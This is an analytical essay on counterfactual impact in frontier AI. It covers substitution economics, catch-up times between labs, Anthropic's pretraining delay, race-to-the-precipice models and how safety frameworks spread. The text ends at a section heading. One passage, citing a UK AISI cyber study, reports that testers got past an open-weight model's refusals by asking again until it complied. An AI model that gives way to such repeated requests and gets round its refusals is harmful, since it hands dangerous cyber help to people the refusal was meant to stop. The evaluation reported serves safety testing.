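When a producer leaves a market, its competitors usually replace some of the lost output, and often replace more as time passes. "Others would build it anyway" could therefore mean that rivals would have built the same systems within a month, or that they would have built half as much three years later. Economists have a simple formula for how much of the lost output competitors replace, and courts have ruled on the same argument when it was used to defend coal mines.

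### The replaced share

Suppose a country's mines produce 1,000 million tonnes of coal a year, and a mine that produces 30 million of those tonnes closes. The price of coal rises, so other mines produce more and buyers use less. The price settles when the extra production and the reduced use add up to the missing 30 million tonnes.

The size of each response depends on an elasticity. The supply elasticity, E_s, is the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, E_d, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases, taken as a positive number. If Q is the size of the market and p is the proportional rise in price, then

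missing output = (E_s × p × Q) + (E_d × p × Q)

The first part is the output that competitors add. Dividing it by the total cancels p and Q:

replaced share = E_s / (E_s + E_d)

With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, competitors replace 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the mine's output. The price rises by 2%, other mines produce about 20 million tonnes more, and buyers use about 10 million tonnes less. Closing the mine would therefore reduce coal use by a third of what it produced, even though its owner could truthfully say that other mines would replace most of its coal.

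Competitors replace everything only if buyers will pay any price, or if competitors can expand without charging more. The share they replace also changes over time, because a mine can add shifts within weeks but needs years to open a new pit. If the supply elasticity were 0.2 in the first year and 3 after a decade, and buyers' elasticity stayed at 0.5, the replaced share would rise from 29% to 86%. But buyers also adjust over time, for example by building gas plants. If their elasticity rose to 1.5 over the decade, the final share would be 67%.

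The formula assumes that the company leaving is small. If it supplied a third of the market, only the other two thirds could expand, and with elasticities of 1 and 0.5 they would replace about 57% of its output instead of 67%. Frontier AI has only a few large companies, so this correction could matter.

### What courts made of the argument

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases American federal land to mining companies, in effect assumed a replaced share of 100% when it approved four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the life of two mines. The mines produced almost 20% of the country's coal, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Tenth Circuit Holds Bureau of Land Management Improperly Relied On Unsupported and Irrational Assumption*. The BLM concluded that refusing the leases was unlikely to reduce national emissions from coal, because other mines would supply the same amount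 of coal.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this reasoning in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The judges said the theory of "perfect substitution" had "contradicted basic economic principles", according to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*. If other mines need a higher price before they will expand, some buyers will use less coal.

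The case was about how the BLM reached its decision. According to Justia's *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the court found the agency's environmental studies arbitrary because they left out relevant data. An agency could still claim that other mines would replace 80% of the coal if it had good evidence.

The Australian case concerned a much smaller mine. Gloucester Resources wanted to dig 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years at Rocky Hill in New South Wales, and argued that other mines would meet the demand if the state refused. Chief Judge Brian Preston of the state's Land and Environment Court dismissed the company's appeal in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019). AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) explains that he was able to reject this "market substitution" defence after reviewing the expert evidence, including evidence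 on the demand for coal.

He might well have refused the mine anyway. *After the (coal) dust settles* (Thomas, Bateman and Reid, 2019) notes that he considered its social and visual impacts a better reason for refusal than its effect on the climate. The climate reasoning has still had some influence. In September 2019 the state's Independent Planning Commission rejected the large Bylong coal mine on similar grounds, according to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*.

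Both courts wanted evidence of substitution, but neither ruling shows that it doesn't happen. By the courts' standard, an AI company would have to say which rivals would replace it, how much of its work they would do, and when.

### How AI differs from coal

Each extra tonne of coal does roughly the same damage, so a court mostly needs to know what share other producers would replace. The worst dangers of AI, however, depend on what the most capable systems can do, so it matters a great deal when someone first builds a system with a dangerous ability. A formula based on quantities does not account for that timing.

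If an AI company closed, its rivals could also use its chips, hire its engineers and raise money from its investors, whereas a closed mine's coal stays in the ground. This tends to make the replaced share higher than for coal.

But AI companies also learn from each other. A coal mine gains when a competitor closes, but an AI company might slow down if it had been copying the competitor's methods. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this argument about China. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distil (distilling a model means training another model on its outputs). In an extreme case, the replaced share could be negative, because rivals would build less without the company than with it.

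There are no good estimates of these elasticities for frontier AI. The best available evidence is how long rivals take to match each new level of capability.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, the highest score at the time. The release dates in Epoch's data show how long other American companies took to match it:

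| Company | First public model to match Gemini 3 Pro | Score | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 79 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 141 |

The exact numbers of days are unreliable because Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 150.8 to 161.4. OpenAI may not have caught up in 23 days, or Anthropic may have caught up in fewer than 79. But the companies' scores have stayed close. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI shared the top score, and Google's best model tied with another of Anthropic's.

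*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He had a reason to make the gap sound short, because he was explaining how much a delay would hurt Anthropic, but the independent figures support him.

He also said that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap "has effectively closed", as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI measured the gap in time, while Stanford compared the models' performance. Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%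 in March 2026, but gaining the last few percent can take months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how soon a capability spreads beyond the companies that sell it. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and checked when a closed model had first matched each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December.

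The measured gap depends on the method because companies release models in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing a model with the next one above it on the frontier gives a different gap from comparing it with the next one below. Raschka's method uses the closed model at the same level or above, so it can count an open model as 64 days behind a closed model that it hasn't quite matched. The lag also grows until the next release, and by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind.

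Rivals may take longer to match the abilities that matter most for safety. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that this gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April. A few months later Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at the upper end of AISI's July range. The two studies used different tests, so the gap may not have widened.

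The kind of replacement matters as well as the date. When DeepSeek's open-weight model refused some of the tasks, the institute's testers asked again until it complied. A closed model's developer can watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can do that for a model people run on their own computers. If open-weight models took over some of a careful company's customers, they could be more dangerous than the model they replaced, even if they were slightly less capable.

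### What the gaps leave out

These gaps measure how soon other companies can follow, which is different from how soon they would have built the same systems alone. If Moonshot matched an Anthropic model after 64 days partly by studying that model's answers, it would have needed longer without Anthropic.

One way to separate the two is to check whether followers fall behind when copying becomes harder. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes Chinese companies have already started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation more difficult. The commenter gives no figures, and Kimi's short lag in November is evidence against a large effect, at least on general tests.

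Public release dates can also overstate how far a rival is behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A rival that releases its system three months after the first company might already have had an equally capable one and spent those months testing it.

A gap of a few months also represents more progress when AI is advancing faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR recently estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. At twice the old rate, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead used to. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If a leader's AI helps its research more than its rivals' AI helps theirs, the lead will grow, and the catch-up times of 2025 and 2026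 will be a poor guide to later ones.

Critics who say Anthropic greatly accelerated AI also have to explain why OpenAI and Google keep reaching the same level within weeks or months. They could answer that those companies learned from Anthropic or hurried because of it, but they would need evidence of what the companies would have done otherwise.

### Chips, staff and money

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would want its chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can usually rent enough computing power within days for a training run like that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. Buying tens of thousands of chips, however, takes roughly half a year. A rival that took over a working data centre could skip much of that wait.

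Slower growth in computing power could slow AI progress considerably. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which progress depends on computing power and better algorithms, and finding better algorithms also takes computing power. In that model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that the assumption about algorithms is contestable, since it rules out AI that rapidly improves itself through better software alone. But if computing power does set the pace, moving chips from one company to another might slow the field very little.

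One company's exit might even speed up the leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have 20 units of computing power and use half for research and half for customers. If one closes and the other four divide its chips and customers equally, each of the four has 25 units. Serving customers takes 12.5 of them, which leaves 12.5 for research instead of 10. The industry does the same amount of research in total, but each remaining company does 25% more. If companies keep their discoveries secret, the next big advance could come sooner because fewer of them are repeating each other's experiments.

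That example assumes rivals get everything, but some of the chips might go to businesses that don't train frontier models, and some of the staff might leave the field. The recruits who, according to Amodei, chose Anthropic for its responsible practices might prefer a university or a nonprofit to a company they had already turned down. Investors could buy shares in OpenAI or Google, or invest outside AI. Nobody seems to have measured how the staff and money would divide.

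The replaced share also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic closed now, the chips it uses would still exist, so the share could be close to one. If nobody had founded Anthropic, chipmakers would have had one fewer large customer and might have built less capacity, so the share could be much lower.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's recent decision to delay pretraining its next model has given forecasters a smaller question to study. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had put it off by at least six weeks, until January. He said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay.

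Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is meant to slow the loop in which each AI model helps build the next.

The six-week delay might have happened anyway. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training in any case. Someone replies that faking the delay would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic's internal schedule from before the decision would settle this.

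The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that the delay was real and estimated that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

The figure is so small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens when a company pauses its larger training runs. The company might catch up to where it would have been, or it might resume at its old pace and stay behind by the full length of the pause. A delay of two to three days out of 42 is about 5% to 7%, close to a full catch-up. This is plausible if researchers keep finding better methods during the six weeks and use them once pretraining begins.

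Amodei called the delay "very substantial", which can also be true. A company can lose customers and prestige by releasing a model six weeks late, even if the delay gives the world only a few extra days.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply repeatedly. Lifland used two milestones: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can fully automate AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and measured the delay to superintelligence.

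| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

A waiting period does not stop research. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. But each new model arrives a little later than it would have, so researchers also wait longer to use it in developing the next one. The total delay can therefore exceed a single waiting period.

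The 14-day estimates are based on the rule staying in place throughout takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. For the longer period, Lifland assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and calls this generous. A company that applied the rule only to major new models would lose less time.

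All the AI Futures Project's figures are medians from wide ranges, and its forecasting model recently made a large error. In August, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated from METR's report that the factor was already 1.7. They responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and could not say confidently why the model had been wrong. If its estimate of how much AI helps with research was wrong, its estimate of how much a company loses by waiting to use a better AI model could be wrong too.

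### Why this does not measure a world without Anthropic

The delay and waiting-period estimates change only the timing of some of Anthropic's work. The company keeps its staff, its chips and everything it has learned since 2021. If Anthropic had never been founded, the world would differ in who employed those people, who bought the chips, what rivals had to copy, and how hard they felt they had to compete.

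Scaling up the result doesn't reliably show how far Anthropic's whole existence has brought dangerous AI forward. Six years contain about 52 periods of six weeks, so at two to three days each, the total would be three and a half to five months. But the two to three days is a small number because Anthropic's researchers keep working while pretraining waits. Without Anthropic, some would have done the same work for a rival and others would not have done it at all.

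So the scaled-up figure could be far too low if the rest of the field depended on what Anthropic discovered. It could also have the wrong sign if the same people would have moved faster at OpenAI with the chips and money that Anthropic used.

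## Does one more company make its rivals move faster or take more risk?

A new AI company can add to the danger without building anything dangerous itself, because its rivals may hurry or cut corners to stay ahead. In the formula for net risk reduction, this effect is the term a. Game theorists have modelled it, and two researchers have tested part of it on volunteers. There is also evidence from the industry's history, but it is good for only one or two episodes.

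### When safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

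Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

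s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With e at 1 and μ at 2, two teams would both be completely safe. Three teams would each choose a safety level of two thirds, so the risk of disaster would be one third. The third team makes everyone more careless because each team is now less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

If all the capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins. It sets its safety level s to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. If each team knows only its own capability c, it sets s to c/(en − e + 1), with the same maximum, where n is the number of teams. The table applies these formulas, from Armstrong and colleagues, to a third team joining two others, with e = 1.

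| What the teams know | Risk when μ = 2 | Risk when μ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rises from 0% to 33% | Stays at 0% |
| Their own capability | Rises from 33% to 50% | Falls from 2.1% to 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | Rises from 42% to 53% | Rises from 12% to 17% |

A high μ means that talent and resources matter much more than skimping on safety. In that case, if teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a third team lowers the risk by making it less likely that a weak one will win. In every other case in the model, an extra team increases the risk or leaves it at zero.

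The model assumes that the new team is just like the others, while AI companies claim to be different. But even a team that cares about safety may cut it. A founder who thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe has an e close to 1, and in the model a high e leads teams to cut safety. OpenAI's founders fit that description well in their early emails about Google and DeepMind.

Companies could lower e by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose every company pledges half of such profits and thinks donated money would do 80% as much good as money it keeps. Then e falls from 1 to about 0.56, and a winner with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.3.

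### Why three labs might take 18 months instead of 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a takeoff that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also keeps a dangerous model in use for more months.

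A lab that finishes early gets its money sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, while its rivals bear part of the danger it adds. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. Faster research makes V larger. Competing labs speed up until

V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

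N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds. If one rule set the same research share for every lab to maximize their combined gains, the labs would speed up only until V = r. One of them would win the prize in any case, so the group would gain nothing by hurrying to win it.

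With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a competing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least 8.3%. Under the common rule, a 0.25% reduction is enough. The competing labs use half their computing power for research, take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 0.06%, 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

The paper takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It sets κ so that three labs spend half their computing power on research. Only the figures for the common rule are results, and that rule is extreme. Labs would cut research by more than 99%, and AI would keep improving mainly because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be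 47%.

The number of labs makes a large difference:

| Competing labs | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A third lab therefore shortens takeoff by almost ten months. In this version, the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, more competition can lead each lab to do less research, but the total risk still rises with every lab from the first to the fifth. Both versions assume that a new lab brings its own chips, so they don't cover rivals taking over the chips of a company that leaves.

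The result depends heavily on κ, which nobody has measured. Halving κ cuts the share of computing power that the three labs use for research from 50% to 8%, a bigger change than removing one of the labs makes. The result also depends on the starting level of danger. At a 75% chance of catastrophe, a competing lab requires 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the common rule does. At a 25% chance, it requires about seven times as much.

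If the risk is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce three labs using half their computing power for research, because impatience and shared danger alone would push them to use more. Surveys of AI researchers give a typical estimate of 5% to 10%, but they didn't ask specifically about a fast takeoff. The model also can't reproduce that 50% share if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

In the model, if every lab published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, the labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. Real companies publish late and keep some discoveries to themselves, so they still have a reason to race.

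Better safety research, on the other hand, leads the labs to speed up. If safety research became 25% more productive and the pace stayed the same, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by doing more capability research, so the risk falls only to 66%. The Chinese factories that expanded after efficiency upgrades lost their gains in a similar way. So an AI company that shares a safety method with its rivals may reduce the risk by less than it would if the pace stayed the same.

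### Would rivals slow down too?

If one of the three labs slowed to the common rule's pace, its rivals would cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. This would lower the risk to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the common rule's improvement. Rivals' response to a small slowdown is less predictable. With N labs, rivals slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps without winning, and speed up if it is less. The threshold is three for three labs, which is exactly the ratio used in the main calculation, and eight for four labs.

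*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the same problem for countries. The case for racing rests on a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these payoffs understate the dangers of racing, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. Lifland relies on the same kind of influence when he argues that the United States should pause AI research partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating a joint slowdown.

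### Do people take more risk when they fall behind?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on an online game that 338 people played in pairs. Each player ran a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more straight away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

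Choosing Unsafe also carried a risk. A winner who chose it in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and a winner who chose it in half the rounds had half that chance.

Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of how much people liked risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

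The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these later results do not establish cause and effect. In the game, the risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Each player had only one opponent, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding a competitor. If AI companies behave like the players, one reckless rival could do more harm than several careful ones.

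### Did OpenAI and Anthropic speed up their rivals?

The evidence from OpenAI's founding is mostly about motives. In April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer told jurors that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). That doesn't show whether Google sped up. Altman's report of DeepMind's counteroffers is secondhand and concerns salaries. Google's research budgets and plans from before and after December 2015 would be much better evidence.

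There is more evidence from after June 2020, when OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the idea, and Meta's leaders weren't interested when their researchers asked for similar resources. DeepMind did shift resources towards language models after GPT-3, though a researcher who had moved there from OpenAI in 2019 had already circulated a memo arguing for the approach.

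Google changed its mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its leaders declared a "code red" and later merged DeepMind with Google's other main AI group, and the combined group built the Gemini models. Google's leaders had already known about the technology and passed up a similar plan, which is good evidence that ChatGPT caused the change. Hao reports that Chinese companies and investors also began funding giant models in earnest only after ChatGPT showed that such models could make money.

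It is harder to say how long Google would have waited otherwise. Anthropic says it had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, but chose not to release it. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT either, another company might still have released a popular chatbot within a year or two. But Anthropic's founders had learned much of what they knew at OpenAI, so Claude is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed.

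Some critics in the AI safety community say that Anthropic's founders had already sped up the field before they left OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Hao, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to build larger models more gradually. In January 2020, he and several future co-founders published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves as its size, data and computing power increase. Rivals could learn the method from the paper, and the race to use it continued. One critic guesses that OpenAI made a product like ChatGPT arrive at least a few years earlier.

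If rivals would soon have scaled up their models anyway, Anthropic's founders did little harm through their work at OpenAI. Google's reluctance before ChatGPT counts against that defence. But the charge is about that work, not about starting Anthropic. Without Anthropic, GPT-3 would still have existed, and the founders might have stayed at OpenAI. The more they sped up OpenAI's progress, the more their departure may have slowed it.

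Amodei also wrote, in September 2026, that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, reaching models worth studying a few years early did little harm, as long as researchers still have the same amount of time to study them before they become dangerous.

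That condition may not hold. ChatGPT also brought in money and competitors, which probably shortened the time between useful models and dangerous ones. In the same essay, he says that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

There is less evidence about Anthropic's own models. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he doesn't say by how much, and he has good reason not to exaggerate the effect. He adds that Anthropic has made mistakes in handling the tension between leading the field and accelerating it.

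Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's approach leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and because Amodei admits that a company in second place can still influence the others. Neither Mowshowitz nor Amodei identifies a decision at a rival that a Claude model caused. An internal memo showing that OpenAI or Google moved up a launch because of Claude would be stronger evidence than the order in which the companies released their models.

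Anthropic may also have slowed its rivals by taking investment they would otherwise have received, but this effect seems unlikely to have been large. Anthropic's first big funding round raised $124 million in May 2021, according to *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's strategy. By early 2025 it could raise $3.5 billion in a round. OpenAI has also raised very large sums, so much of Anthropic's money was probably new to the industry.

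### Could a company still stop?

Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The lock-in question is whether Anthropic would be able to stop at that point, and whether its rivals would too.

OpenAI also promises in its Charter to stop competing under certain conditions. In May 2026, Altman testified that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money the company needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic had spent less freely, but it was still on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash in 2025 than it took in and did not expect to break even until 2028.

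These commitments matter most if a company has to keep paying after it stops training new models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $50 billion a year and owes $30 billion a year for data centres under long contracts. It stops training but keeps selling its old models. Within a year, half its customers leave for better models, and its income falls to $25 billion. It can no longer pay for the data centres, even if it dismisses all its staff. If it owed only $10 billion a year, it could stop training and survive.

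A company could stop building more dangerous systems and still use the chips in its data centres to serve customers. But its rivals are only months behind, so if it stopped alone, they would soon offer better systems. It would then lose customers much faster than if its rivals had stopped too.

Staff may be easier to redirect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. But investors and employees who own shares would still lose money if the company stopped. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, according to *Two Anthropics*, and people who buy at such prices are counting on years of growth.

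Selling shares to the public adds many more owners with the same interest, and a share price that reacts at once to bad news. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its mission against profit. This makes them legally freer to stop than the directors of an ordinary company, but Anthropic would still have the same bills to pay.

*Two Anthropics* points out that Anthropic's strategy is itself a source of lock-in, because it requires the company to stay commercially competitive. Under this strategy, evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous can also be a reason to keep building it, since careless rivals would then be more dangerous too.

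Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining shows that the company can still put safety ahead of its schedule. The delay is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic could stop, because it kept its customers and went on with its research.

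## Did safety practices spread because of the company that claims credit for them?

Rivals can copy a company's safety practices as well as its speed. In the formula for net risk reduction, the company gets credit for b(1 − t), where b is the benefit of spreading its safety work and t is the share of that benefit that would have come anyway. Amodei's "race to the top" is a claim that b is large and t is small. Anthropic was first, or close to first, with several practices its rivals now share. But rivals were often also under pressure from governments, other laboratories and accidents to adopt these practices, so the fact that Anthropic came first doesn't show that it caused them to.

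### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei describes several ways Anthropic can influence safety across the industry. Other companies can adopt its safety techniques once it publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented staff, so competitors match those practices to keep hiring, and customers and journalists sometimes add to the pressure. Detailed reports about risk help the public oversee the industry, and lobbying can turn a voluntary practice into law.

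The spread of published techniques is the easiest to trace. In October 2023, Anthropic showed how a sparse autoencoder, a small added network, could separate a language model's internal activity into features that people can understand. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions in mid-2024. But a few independent researchers with far less money had posted similar results weeks before Anthropic did. By the dominance test, this step did not need a frontier company. However, the independent team had built on earlier work from Anthropic, so its success does not show what would have happened without the company.

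Competition for staff is harder to trace. Amodei says recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, but he doesn't name a company or a practice, and a company could take an interest in a practice without adopting it. He also hears mainly from people who chose Anthropic. People who picked a rival for higher pay or fewer restrictions may have sent the opposite message. A rival's own records would be better evidence, such as a memo proposing a new safeguard because three candidates had asked about it.

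Rivals have to obey a law whether or not they admire the company that lobbied for it, and the law may hurt them more than it hurts that company. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia accused Anthropic of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" and said this was no race to the top (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia is not a neutral judge, because it sells the chips whose export Anthropic wants to restrict, but an investigator should still ask who gains from a proposed rule.

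### Safety frameworks after 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to particular dangerous abilities and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, an order that fits Amodei's account.

But others had been working on the same idea. In May 2023, a paper led by DeepMind researchers, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and using the results to decide whether to train or release them. The nonprofit ARC Evals, now METR, helped develop the idea of a scaling policy. The UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised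 to publish frameworks by early 2025. Google DeepMind had published its framework four days earlier.

*Two Anthropics* objects that shared pressure from regulators could explain why the frameworks look alike. The timing of later frameworks supports this objection. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell. Anthropic's example had been public for 17 months by then and had not been enough to get them to publish.

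But some of the pressure from governments may have come from Anthropic. The UK's 2023 list of recommended practices began with "responsible capability scaling", a phrase very close to the title of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If officials borrowed the idea, Anthropic and ARC Evals deserve some credit for what the summits achieved.

The size of that credit depends on timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's framework lowers risk by one percentage point, spread evenly over five years, and that without Anthropic it would have appeared 14 months later, at the February 2025 deadline. Those 14 months are about 23% of the five years, so t is about 0.77 and Anthropic can claim about 0.23 of a percentage point.

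There is some evidence that the frameworks changed what companies did. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step for its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies had set their thresholds for these protections in advance, so OpenAI might have acted in July whatever Anthropic did in May. By contrast, xAI published a draft framework and then launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report.

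Anthropic has also acknowledged that its example had limited influence. When it loosened its policy in February 2026, it explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for, according to The Greek Courier (2026).

### California's SB 53

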